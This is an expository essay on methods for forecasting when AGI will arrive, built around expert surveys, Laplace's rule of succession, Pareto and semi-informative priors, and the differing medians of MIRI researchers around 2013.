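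Simpler questions can lead to a different answer. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most said 10% of the way or less, often 5%, and they tended not to think that progress was accelerating. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years, about the figure Grace drew from the answers, and at 5% it takes 400. But when other surveys asked researchers directly for a date, they tended to expect AGI around the middle of the century.

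An advantage of Hanson's question is that people answer it from experience of a field they know. But it assumes that they can tell how far the field still has to go, and that progress will continue at the same rate. Muehlhauser had given reasons to doubt both assumptions in his discussion of software trends. Grace thought the discrepancy deserved a proper study, starting with a larger version of Hanson's survey.

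### How far off could the surveys be?

Grace agreed that surveys and public predictions probably included too many optimists, but she thought this bias could be measured. She looked for groups whose members had self-selected for optimism to different degrees. AGI researchers have presumably done so more than other AI researchers, and in the predictions Armstrong had used, their median date was about two decades earlier. Their predictions looked much like the more optimistic half of the other researchers' predictions, as expected if AGI research attracted mainly the optimists in the field.

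The gap between surveys and public statements was also modest, between 0 and 23 years. From such differences, Grace concluded that selection for optimism probably moves the median by a few decades at most. AI Impacts, which she co-founded, also expected an effect of less than a few decades, but its estimate comes from the same line of research, so it isn't independent support.

If Grace was right, the surveys are still useful, because readers can correct for the optimism that makes the reported dates too early. If "a few decades" means up to 30 years, a survey median of 2040 becomes a median between 2040 and 2070. This would narrow the answer considerably, since Muehlhauser's limits at a 70% threshold allow medians in 2020 or 2300.

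The direction of the bias is less certain than that calculation assumes. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson observed that researchers remembered the field's failed predictions and tried hard to stay respectable, for instance by focusing on programs with narrow abilities. This caution could lead them to give later dates than they privately believed, which might offset some of the optimism.

The size of the bias is uncertain too. Comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers doesn't show how far AI researchers as a whole differ from equally well-informed people who chose another career. Grace had some data on futurists and other people, but those groups were very small. Her list of surveys includes a 2005 poll with a median of 2085, 45 years later than the median at the 2009 AGI conference. Many respondents to the 2005 poll were probably not AI experts, so selection and knowledge could both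 have contributed to the gap. The 41% who voted "never" at the Dartmouth meeting also disagreed with the AGI researchers, but their disagreement can't be measured in years.

Even a perfect correction for selection would only show what a representative group of experts believed, and the whole group could be wrong. Bostrom, who had helped run two of the surveys, warned against drawing strong conclusions from them because of small samples, selection bias and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinion. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* is more favorable. It says the surveys are very likely inaccurate and biased, but would have to be extremely so to be worth ignoring, especially when people have few other good sources of information.

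The two positions are compatible if the surveys influence a forecast without determining it. Someone in 2013 might have had a median of 2300 only because nothing seemed to rule it out. Learning that most groups of specialists had medians between 2035 and 2050, with a likely bias of a few decades, would be a good reason for that person to choose a much earlier median, but not to adopt the specialists' range of dates as well. The specialists gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2070 in the interviews, by 2075 at the AGI conference and by 2150 in Oxford, so even a forecaster who trusted them would not know how long the late tail should be.

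## What can be inferred from decades of work without AGI?

The limits in the 2012 review and the 2013 essay do not determine how a forecaster should spread probability over the years. Muehlhauser and Salamon described a coin-toss model for doing so in a footnote to the review. They imagined tossing a weighted coin once a year until it lands on the side that means AGI arrives that year. Nobody knows how the coin is weighted. If the tosses began in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, the coin had come up "no AGI" 56 times in a row by 2012.

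The decades without AGI make a high yearly chance of its arrival implausible. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of 56 years without it would be 0.9^56, or about 0.3%. If the yearly chance were 1%, it would be 57%. A forecaster who thought the two rates equally likely in 1956 should by 2012 have thought the 1% rate about 200 times as likely as the 10% rate.

Half a century of failure is strong evidence that AGI is not the kind of technology that arrives within a decade or so of the first attempt, but it hardly distinguishes an average wait of centuries from one of millions of years. A yearly chance of 0.5% means an average wait of 200 years, and it would produce 56 failures in a row 76% of the time. If the average wait were two million years, 56 failures in a row would be practically certain. Someone who initially thought these two waits equally likely would end up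 assigning 43% to 200 years and 57% to two million. To get a median date, a forecaster therefore also needs a prior over the possible yearly chances.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same problem in the eighteenth century, when he asked how confident people should be that an unbroken run will continue. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that Laplace gave the unknown chance a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

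If the yearly chance of AGI is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1). So before the first toss, the chance of 56 failures in a row was 1/57, and the chance of 56 failures followed by another m failures was 1/(57 + m). Dividing 1/(57 + m) by 1/57 gives the chance that AGI takes more than m further years, given that it had not arrived by 2012:

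57/(57 + m)

For m = 1, the chance of no AGI is 57/58, leaving a 1/58, or 1.7%, chance that AGI arrives in the next year. In general, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial after n failures and no successes.

The table compares the result with two other distributions that have the same median of 57 years. One has a constant hazard rate that the forecaster knows exactly. The other is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years, which suits someone who thinks AGI will arrive around 2069, give or take a couple of decades.

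| Chance of AGI within | Laplace's rule | Known constant hazard rate | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| 20 years | 26% | 22% | 3% |
| 30 years | 34% | 31% | 9% |
| 57 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 years | 78% | 91% | almost 100% |

All three forecasters have the same median date, but the one who uses Laplace's rule assigns about 15 times as much probability to AGI arriving within ten years as the one who uses the bell curve does. The forecaster who uses Laplace's rule also assigns a 22% chance to AGI taking more than two centuries.

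The gap in the first ten years arises mainly because the bell curve's standard deviation of 20 years already implies a good deal of confidence about the date. The chance of AGI in that period is only 1% under the bell curve, while a forecaster who knows the coin's weight exactly still puts it at 11%. Uncertainty about the weight matters more for late dates, where it raises the chance of waiting over 200 years from 9% to 22%.

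Laplace's rule gives a very wide forecast, with an 80% credible interval from about 2018 to 2525. Its 61% chance of AGI by 2100 is within the limits that Muehlhauser and Salamon set. The forecast also satisfies the 2013 essay, even on the strictest reading, where "confident" means more than 50% sure, because it gives AGI a 35% chance by 2043 and a 64% chance by 2113. Unlike those limits, the forecast assigns a probability to every year.

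### A wait that keeps getting longer

Under Laplace's rule, the hazard rate falls as failures accumulate. It was 1/58 in 2012 and would be 1/115 in 2069 if AGI had still not arrived. The coin's chance of success is fixed in this model, but each failure is further evidence that this chance is low, so a forecaster's estimate of it keeps dropping.

The median wait also grows, from 57 years in 2012 to 114 years in 2069. By contrast, Armstrong and Sotala found that people in every decade tended to put AGI about twenty years away. A forecaster who applied the rule consistently would have estimated a median wait of 21 years in 1976 and 41 years in 1996.

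The average wait is infinite. A forecaster calculates it by adding the chances that the wait will last more than 0 years, more than 1 year, more than 2 years and so on, which gives 57/57 + 57/58 + 57/59 + …. The terms shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit. The first thousand terms add up to about 170 years, and the first million to about 560. The average is infinite because the coin might have an extremely small chance of success, and even a very unlikely wait can greatly raise the average if it is long enough.

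Although the average wait is infinite, AGI is certain to arrive eventually in this model, because Laplace's prior gives no probability to a coin that can never succeed. An infinite average is useless as a summary, so forecasters who use such distributions report medians or the chance of arrival by a given year.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar result about a different event, an intelligence explosion. In its model, the wait becomes very long as a growth parameter gets closer to a critical value from above. The probability of a long wait would fall exponentially if forecasters knew the parameter, but if they don't know it and it could be arbitrarily close to the critical value, the probability of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite even when an explosion is certain. In an illustrative calculation with a median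 wait of about 17 months, the probability of waiting more than five years is 15%, and more than ten years, 7.4%. Doubling the time roughly halves the probability, as in Laplace's rule once m is much larger than 57.

### Why Fallenstein and Mennen forecast taxiing

Fallenstein and Mennen used this kind of distribution to predict the start of "taxiing", not the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quotes the passage where they explain the term by comparing AGI's arrival to a plane taking off.

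The coin-toss model suits a forecaster who knows only how long researchers have tried without success. It no longer fits once researchers can see what remains to be done. Suppose they discover in 2040 that AGI needs three more components, each of which will take about four years to build. From then on, a forecaster would use that schedule and ignore the number of years since 1956. The coin-toss model can therefore be used to predict when researchers will learn what remains to be done, but not what happens after that.

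Forecasting the start of taxiing also takes into account that nobody in 2013 could see how much work remained, which the coin-toss model leaves out. Suppose taxiing had not begun in 2012 and always takes ten years. AGI then cannot arrive before 2022, although Laplace's rule gives a 15% chance that it will. If the formula 57/(57 + m) applies to the start of taxiing, the chance of AGI within 30 years is the chance that taxiing begins within 20, which is 26% instead of 34%. The median wait for AGI rises from 57 years to 67.

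A forecast based on Laplace's rule always gives more probability to the next three months than to any later three months, and the same is true of the next year or the next five years. A participant in the online discussion *Forecasting thread AI timelines* objected that people had plenty of information against such an early arrival, and suggested a curve that rises to a bump before declining as Laplace's rule implies. A taxiing stage of uncertain length partly answers this objection, because it would produce such a bump in the arrival distribution. But the distribution for the start of taxiing would still be highest at the beginning, so anyone who thinks the path to AGI won't become clear next year either can raise the same objection to that distribution.

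Taxiing is also harder to recognize than arrival. Judging by his failed 1965 prediction, Herbert Simon would have said that AI was already taxiing. And if the last missing piece is a sudden insight, AGI might arrive with hardly any taxiing. Fallenstein and Mennen's approach is most useful if researchers can reliably see what work remains long before it is finished, as Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped they could for brain emulation.

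### Three arguments for a Pareto distribution

For the time until taxiing begins, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, chose a Pareto distribution. If T years have already passed, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

(T/(T + t)) to the power α

where α is a positive number that determines how quickly the probability falls. When α is 1, the formula is T/(T + t), which is almost the same as Laplace's 57/(57 + m). According to a footnote in the report on AGI timelines that Open Philanthropy published in 2021, their favored distribution is what Laplace's rule becomes when the time between tosses shrinks to zero.

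Fallenstein and Mennen supported the choice with dimensional analysis, with a connection to stable distributions, and with an unknown exponential hazard rate.

Dimensional analysis uses the units of the quantities in a formula to narrow down what form the formula can take. Suppose the only length of time a forecaster can use is T, the time since research began. A probability has no units, so it must stay the same whether the forecaster measures time in years or months. The chance of waiting more than t further years can then depend only on the ratio of t to T. For example, the chance of another 10 years of failure after the first 10 must equal the chance of another 50 after the first 50.

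If a wait of any length has a 1/2 chance of doubling, a wait that has reached 10 years has a 1/2 chance of reaching 20, a 1/4 chance of reaching 40 and a 1/8 chance of reaching 80. Each doubling multiplies the probability by the same factor, and only a power law does this. The argument doesn't determine the factor. A factor of 1/2 corresponds to a power law with exponent α = 1, which after 56 years of failure gives a median further wait of 56 years. With α = 2 the median further wait is 23 years, and with α = 0.5 it is 168.

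The weak point is the assumption that T is the only relevant length of time. A forecaster in 2013 also knew that Moore's law had a doubling time of about two years, that a research career lasts about forty years, and how many decades other ambitious technologies had taken. If any of these matters, the probability can depend on more than the ratio of t to T, and the distribution need not be Pareto.

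The argument from stable distributions applies to a wait made up of many stages. If the stages are independent and similar, and their lengths have a finite variance, the total approaches a normal distribution as the number of stages grows. For example, sixteen stages that each take five years on average, with a standard deviation of five years, take 80 years on average in total, with a standard deviation of 20. But if very long delays are common enough to make the variance infinite, the total approaches a stable distribution that is not normal. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies of it gives the same shape on a larger scale. In the non-normal ones, the probability of very large values falls as a power of the value, as in a Pareto distribution, so a single long stage can account for most of the wait.

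To use this argument, a forecaster must already believe that the individual stages have heavy tails. Someone who thinks each discovery will take between two and twenty years will get something close to a bell curve instead. The argument also concerns only the far end of the distribution, so it doesn't help determine whether the chance of taxiing within ten years is 15% or 1%. That comparison led Fallenstein and Mennen to recommend more emphasis on short-term strategies.

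The argument from an unknown hazard rate is the continuous-time version of the coin-toss model. If the hazard rate were known, the waiting time would have an exponential distribution. A forecaster who doesn't know the rate has to average over many exponential distributions. Those with low rates decay most slowly, so they determine the tail of the average. With a suitable prior over the rates, the average is exactly a Pareto distribution.

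### Where the 57 years come from

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, worked through the continuous version and showed how much the result depends on the prior. They began with two imaginary seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial, so Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the decade is divided into more trials, the answer approaches 50%.

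Ada and Byron disagree because a uniform prior over the chance of an earthquake in a decade is a different assumption from a uniform prior over the chance in a year. Before seeing any data, Ada gives a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2, while Byron gives it 1/11. For AGI, the choice between years and months makes almost no difference by 2012, since 56 years is already many trials. But the earthquake example shows that a uniform prior is a substantive assumption about the world, even though it looks like a neutral way to express ignorance.

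Sevilla and Erdil therefore looked for a prior that would not depend on the unit of time. The one they found gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so a rate between 0.1% and 1% a year is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. But if an event has never happened, this prior leaves so much weight on rates near zero that the formula gives a 100% chance of no success, however long the period. To avoid this, they added one imaginary "virtual success" to the record, which made the chance of no success T/(T + t). They warned that this makes low rates unlikely by assumption, so the formula is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

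The virtual success in Laplace's rule greatly changes the forecast for AGI. Suppose a forecaster adds no virtual success and gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the yearly chance of AGI, from one in a million to certainty. After 56 years without AGI, this forecaster gives it about an 8% chance of arriving within the next 57 years, where Laplace's rule gives 50%. The forecaster's median wait is about 5,600 years. Both forecasts use the coin-toss model and the same 56 failures, and both priors could be described as expressing ignorance.

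So the median of 57 years depends on both the failures and a prior that gives little probability to very small yearly chances. Before any failures, Laplace's uniform prior gives only a 0.5% probability to an average wait of more than 200 years, and after 56 failures it still gives just 25%. A person whose uncertainty is "in the exponent", as Scott Aaronson's was, has no reason to begin with that prior.

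### The start date and the amount of work

Under Laplace's rule, the median remaining wait for AGI is one year longer than the time already spent working on it, so the estimate depends largely on the chosen start date. A forecaster in 2012 who counted from 1956 would get a median of 57 more years, while one who counted from 2000 would get 13.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on this method. He first applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 and found a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 1800, around the start of the industrial revolution, gave 7%, and counting from 2000 gave 43%.

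None of these start dates is absurd. The count should begin when success first becomes a serious possibility, since earlier failures are uninformative. Davidson chose 2000 as a late start date because around then a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as one estimate attributed to the human brain. If AGI was impossible without that much hardware, we can't learn anything from twentieth-century failures about how hard it is to build now. The Dartmouth conference, which marks the beginning of AI as an organized field, isn't necessarily the right starting point, because a field can exist for decades before it has the tools it needs.

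Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when only a few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2012, when thousands did. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made this criticism with their example of the ditch digger who gets help. The obvious correction is to toss the coin once for every year of work by one researcher, but this changes the forecast drastically. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success before the total amount of work doubles is about one half. If the total grows by 11% a year, it doubles in less than seven years, so the median wait is less than seven years and the chance of AGI within 30 years is 96%. Davidson's own version of this calculation gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036.

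Davidson did not accept that result. When effort grows exponentially, counting each researcher-year equally puts most of the probability into about twenty years, which is too precise for someone who doesn't know how much effort AGI requires. Research also tends to have diminishing returns, so the millionth researcher-year probably contributes less than the thousandth. He therefore tossed the coin each time total researcher-years grew by 1%. In a field that grows at a steady rate, this gives the same number of tosses every year, as in the original model. AI gets more tosses if it grows faster than a typical field, which Davidson assumed grows by 4.3% a year. Growth of 11% gives AI about two and a half times as many.

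A commenter on Davidson's later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* pointed out another weakness of the coin-toss model. Coin tosses are independent, but researchers build on each other's work, so the chance of success should rise over time. Davidson had already tested this by modeling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. The yearly chance of AGI was then much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the coin-toss model's, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain can't rule out that only one does. This reply works only for forecasters who lack that knowledge. Anyone who could see in 2012 that several hard steps remained had a reason to give AGI a lower chance over the next few years.

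### A 50% chance in 1956

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives an absurd answer for the beginning of AI research. Before any trial has failed, the rule gives a 1/(0 + 2), or 50%, chance of success on the next one. With yearly trials, someone who used the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year chance would have been 99%. People knew even then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

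The same thing happens with other events that have never occurred. When builders finished London's Gherkin tower in 2003, the rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. People could tell this was too high without waiting to see whether the tower stood, because they already knew that new towers rarely collapse.

Davidson argued that 56 years of failure have corrected only part of the rule's early optimism, so it isn't enough for a defender to reply that nobody proposed using the rule in 1956. A forecaster who starts with a lower chance than the rule gives, and then sees the same failures, still ends up with a lower chance. The starting point stops mattering only when the record is much longer than the wait a person would have expected in advance. Davidson thought this might be true of Christianity, whose 2,000 years of existence are the main reason to expect it to last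 a long time. It isn't true of AGI if a reasonable person in 1956 would have expected the work to take centuries.

Davidson noted that the Pareto distribution has the same fault. When T is very small, T/(T + t) is close to zero for any ordinary t, so the formula makes success almost certain soon after the start. One year into the research, it would give a 91% chance of success within the next ten years. For taxiing, the formula implies that the pioneers of the 1950s should have been nearly sure of seeing the whole path to AGI by the late 1960s.

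### Davidson's semi-informative priors

To fix the method, Davidson replaced Laplace's prior with a family of priors. He called them semi-informative because he used some general knowledge about technology to choose among them. A forecaster has to choose a start date, a definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number of virtual successes, which determines how fast the estimate falls after each failure. Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

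If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). For someone in 2012 who counted calendar years from 1956, the chance of waiting more than m further years is then

(N + 55)/(N + 55 + m)

and for N = 2 this is Laplace's 57/(57 + m). The next table shows how the 2012 forecast changes with the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 30 years | AGI by 2100 | Median further wait |
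|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 15% | 34% | 61% | 57 years |
| 1/100 | 6% | 16% | 36% | 155 years |
| 1/300 | 3% | 8% | 20% | 355 years |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 1,055 years |

Davidson preferred first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based these on how often comparable projects succeed, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, or inventions that transform work and society. He thought anything above 1/50 or below 1/3000 would be hard to justify, but admitted that the choice of comparisons was highly subjective.

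These numbers weaken the case for the limits in the MIRI texts, at least if a forecaster has no other evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2113 is 22%, so the forecaster is 78% sure that it is more than a century away. Muehlhauser's essay rules this out if "confident" means more than 70% sure. With a first-trial probability below about 1/740, the chance of AGI by 2100 is under 10%, which the 2012 review also rejected. The years of failure do not support the limits on their own, so Muehlhauser and Salamon would have had to defend them with the particular reasons they gave, such as brain emulation and the factors that could speed up research.

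Davidson's final estimate was higher than the calendar-year model alone would give because he also counted other kinds of trials. With his central first-trial probability and a 1956 start date, counting calendar years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and counting researcher-years gave 8%. When he counted 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, and gave half the weight to a later start date, he got 15%. Researchers and computing power were both increasing quickly, so he expected many more trials in the following years than a count of calendar years would give. He combined the different versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version under which the failures up to 2020 were unlikely.

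| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start date of 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight for calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight for researcher-year trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight for computing-power trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight for AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
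| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The 8% was a prior as of the end of 2020. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the computing power they used, and whether AGI had arrived. They would not know what AI systems could do or how fast they were improving. Davidson acknowledged that some people consider this evidence the most important. He expected it to lower the probability for the years just after 2020, since the best systems at that time were far less capable than AGI.

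Davidson also concluded that, in this framework, past failures could not be the main justification for giving AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the yearly chance fell only from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/364 at the end of 2020, because a person who expects a project to take centuries learns little from 64 years without success. A forecaster who had started with Laplace's 1/2 would have had to lower it to 1/66. To justify a forecast below 5%, someone would have needed to believe before AI research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or to have evidence about AI itself that the framework leaves out.

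## Why did colleagues who all said they did not know differ by decades?

In 2013, three people at MIRI knew a good deal about AI itself, which is evidence that Davidson's framework leaves out, but their median dates for AGI still differed by decades. Yudkowsky's was about 2035, Muehlhauser's was about 2065, and that of Carl Shulman, another MIRI researcher, was about 2080. All three described themselves as very uncertain.

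In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on how quickly AI might improve itself, Yudkowsky summed up his view of when AGI will arrive as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He added that even an "I don't know" has to correspond to some probability distribution over decades. He and Shulman both had very broad credible intervals, but their medians were too far apart to ignore, and he was trying to work out why.

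In the first version of the report, Yudkowsky gave his median as 2035 and Shulman's as 2080. A reader asked for the calculation behind 2035, since the date affected how MIRI used its resources. Yudkowsky didn't provide one. He replied that trying to time the intelligence explosion was in many ways a huge distraction, and suggested removing the dates. In the version he revised that September, he wrote only that his median was forty-five years earlier than Shulman's.

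The table also includes a reader who challenged Muehlhauser's date. Its last column is based on the assumption that AI research began around 1953 and moved toward AGI at a steady pace. On that assumption, someone who expects AGI in 2035 must think that by 2013 researchers had completed 60 of the 82 years of work needed.

| Forecaster | Median | Event | Stated assumption | Share of the journey covered by 2013 |
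|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader | about 2025 | AGI that rapidly improves itself | more funding | 83% |
| Yudkowsky | about 2035 | intelligence explosion | none | 73% |
| Muehlhauser | about 2065 | AGI | no general halt to science | 54% |
| Shulman | about 2080 | AI that can do almost anything a person can | no catastrophe that stops progress | 47% |

The different assumptions do not explain the gap. Leaving out futures in which science stops makes a median earlier, so if Yudkowsky had left them out, as Shulman did, their medians would have been at least as far apart.

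The estimates might differ partly because they were about different events. Yudkowsky thought an AI could start an intelligence explosion while it was still much less capable than the best human computer scientists. He treated each new program that searched more possibilities than any equally intelligent predecessor as another trial. Since no trial had yet succeeded, the next one had much less than a 50% chance of succeeding under Laplace's rule, but there would be many more trials in the coming decades.

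Laplace's rule could not settle the matter either, since counting from 1992 gives a median of 2035 and counting from 1947 gives 2080.

### What Yudkowsky and Shulman disagreed about

Shulman and Yudkowsky had argued about their dates in January 2013, in the comments under ahartell's blog post *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013). Shulman wrote that his median was near the end of the century. He did not consider this a solid estimate, and said he would change it a lot if people with strong records in forecasting projects such as DAGGRE disagreed. Yudkowsky found the date "enormously optimistic", because he expected AGI to be disastrous by default and a late date would leave more time to prepare. When he asked Shulman in person for an exact median, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

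Shulman argued mainly from past progress. Researchers had worked on AI for sixty years or more while computers rapidly became cheaper, so their results reflected better hardware as well as better ideas. He expected hardware to improve much more slowly later in the century. In games, speech, vision and navigation, big software innovations did not seem to be coming any faster. If those trends continued, machines were still decades from human performance on many tasks that seemed far easier than AGI. He also cited Hanson's survey but noted that Hanson had not covered the fastest-improving fields.

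Yudkowsky replied that he would have to change his mind about too many things to accept that AGI would arrive as late as 2120 without a great catastrophe beforehand. He would have to believe that Moore's law had nearly stopped by about 2033 and that academic AI research had stagnated. The machine learning methods that financial traders were paying for would have stopped improving, stayed secret or never led to anything general. Nanotechnology would have fallen short of its supporters' hopes, and regulation would have held back biotechnology indefinitely. Sandberg would have been wrong about nearly everything to do with brain emulation.

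Shulman thought Moore's law could reasonably falter within the 10 to 20 years that Yudkowsky had mentioned, because chip features were due to reach the size of atoms by then. He also thought nanotechnology enthusiasts had been too optimistic so far. Even if scientists learned to engineer more intelligent children within 10 to 20 years, he allowed another 10 years for parents to adopt the methods widely and 20 for the children to reach their productive prime. They would reach it between 2053 and 2063, so most of the benefit to research would come in the last quarter of the century.

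One reader asked whether AGI would arrive early if one item on Yudkowsky's list were false. Another answered that the list was not a set of causes. If a garage floor is wet, it probably rained, and tools left on the lawn have probably rusted, but the rust did not wet the floor. For the same reason, multiplying the probabilities of Yudkowsky's items does not give the chance of a late arrival.

The evidence Shulman cited on brain emulation suggests a slightly earlier date for AGI than his own estimate. Sandberg's simulation gave results centered around 2075 for emulation, and anyone who fully accepts that median cannot have a later one for AGI. But Shulman called the simulation's assumptions debatable, and Sandberg was unsure when neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough to emulate it.

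Sotala suggested another route. Researchers had built implants that replaced parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. If such implants became routine, they could also record surrounding brain activity and help scientists learn how the rest of the brain works. Sotala thought the timing depended on making small enough chips and connecting them to the brain without infection or rejection, but he did not estimate how long either would take.

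Another commenter, Joshua Fox, was surprised that the institute's researchers had not agreed on a distribution long before. He was alluding to the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same prior must have equal current probabilities if each knows the other's, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Yudkowsky said that he had not heard Shulman's date before and that it was outside the range he thought they shared. Shulman replied that they had discussed similar dates the previous year. Even if they had exchanged all their evidence, the theorem would not have required them to agree unless they had the same prior, and priors matter a great deal when there is so little data on how hard AGI is.

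### Muehlhauser's 2065 and a reader's 2025

Muehlhauser gave his median of about 2065 in an online discussion in the summer of 2013. The year before, he had told Reddit users that he had a "pretty wide probability distribution" for superhuman AI, with a mode, or most likely date, around 2060. The two dates are consistent, because a distribution with a long late tail usually has a median later than its mode. He also told the Reddit users that many people in AI expected superhuman AI sooner, including Rich Sutton, who wrote the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning.

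He did not show how he had reached 2065, and referred readers to his May essay for the preliminaries. AI was progressing about as he expected, so no published result had changed his estimate. The only thing that had changed it was the 2008 financial crisis. As he learned how serious the crisis was and how little governments and other elites had done about its causes, he came to expect less economic growth and moved his estimate later.

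A systems engineer who was thinking of donating to MIRI found Muehlhauser's date for AGI disturbing, because their own was about 2025. The engineer rejected each of his reasons to expect delay. They argued that programmers were learning to spread work across many processors, so Moore's law would continue in the sense that mattered, which was computation per dollar. In this reader's view, better hardware would also keep making new discoveries possible, a social collapse might not stop a lone programmer, and businesses would not turn down such a profitable technology.

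The reader based the date on a plan to build OpenCog Prime, a design that existed mostly on paper. The reader estimated that this would take about ten years with the developers and money then available. The reader added half again for overruns, making fifteen, but then went back to about ten because a breakthrough was expected to attract more funding. Muehlhauser thought OpenCog looked unpromising and asked for the one document most likely to change his mind. The reader's confidence came from a draft book of about a thousand pages, which was hard to recommend to a sceptic.

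The reader also accused Muehlhauser of inconsistency for arguing that experts were unreliable on this question while giving a date, 2065, in the middle of the range of respectable expert opinion. The reader distrusted the experts too, since few had studied the specific problems of AGI, but admitted that this was also a reason to disregard the reader's own opinion.

Muehlhauser did not answer this charge in his reply, but he could have defended 2065 as an expert date corrected for optimism, the kind of correction Grace later proposed. Adding two decades to the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey gives a date between 2060 and 2070. In his later study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser judged their survey of the most-cited AI authors to be the only one that avoided the problems he had found in the others. For a 50% chance, those authors gave an average date of 2072 and a median of 2050, and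 2065 lies between the two. He did not have these results in 2013, but they show that someone who distrusts experts can still arrive at a date close to theirs. The reader could fairly have asked how large his correction was.

### How a forecaster could earn a wide interval

Yudkowsky's report describes a way to derive a credible interval from assumptions instead of choosing one that feels wide enough. A forecaster first specifies many possible growth curves, formulas that relate investment in research to its returns. The forecaster then discards the combinations of curves that history contradicts and averages over the rest, giving more weight to simple and regular ones. Fitting a single curve to the past would produce a narrower forecast, but only by assuming that the forecaster knows which curve is right.

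In a simple version for AGI, total research effort might double every 7, 15 or 30 years, and AGI might need 2, 8 or 64 times the effort that people had put in by 2013. Each cell gives the date when AGI would arrive.

| Effort doubles every | 2 times the effort | 8 times the effort | 64 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2020 | 2034 | 2055 |
| 15 years | 2028 | 2058 | 2103 |
| 30 years | 2043 | 2103 | 2193 |

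If all nine cases are equally likely, the median date is 2055. Suppose records show effort doubling about every 15 years. That would rule out the first and last rows and shrink the range from 2020–2193 to 2028–2103, but the median would move only to 2058. The records do not help us choose between the columns, because nobody has built an AGI and measured how much effort it took.

Yudkowsky made the same point about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1988 that Moore's law would eventually lead to a computer with the power of a human brain. By 2008, several years ahead of his prediction, engineers had built a computer that met his estimate of the brain's power, but it was not an AGI. Yudkowsky argued that even if hardware mattered most, the amount AGI required would be much less certain than Moore's law, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number."

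He also warned against intervals that are too wide. Moore's law had been fairly steady for decades. If a forecaster's method still produces intervals "going off in all directions" despite that record, the forecaster is learning too little from the evidence or started with overly ignorant priors. Someone who has watched chips improve for forty years should not consider a doubling time of two months as plausible as one of two years. But AGI has no comparable record to test the method on, and Yudkowsky expected a good model to confirm that the date was very uncertain.

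Yudkowsky proposed finding out why two people disagree by writing down each person's curves separately and then putting them into a common model, so that everyone can see which assumptions lead to which conclusions. He and Shulman could then have checked how much of their forty-five-year difference came from Moore's law and how much from the difficulty of the software, but he left this work as an open problem.

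Even a very wide probability distribution makes some outcomes unlikely. Yudkowsky noted that if people can't predict a quantity on a wide logarithmic scale, it probably isn't close to any particular value. Suppose the wait for AGI from 2013 could be anything from 1 to 1,000 years, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The chance that AGI arrives in the 2020s is then only about 13%. The reader who expected AGI around 2025 thought it more likely than not to arrive in that decade, and needed strong evidence about OpenCog to justify raising the probability from 13% to above 50%.

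### Equally wide intervals with different chances

Yudkowsky and Shulman did not publish their full distributions. The next table uses their medians, but its other figures are invented. Each forecaster is given an 80% credible interval 100 years wide, and probability rises in a straight line between the dates shown.

| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI by | 2018 | 2038 |
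| 50% chance of AGI by | 2035 | 2080 |
| 90% chance of AGI by | 2118 | 2138 |
| Chance within 20 years (by 2033) | 45% | 8% |
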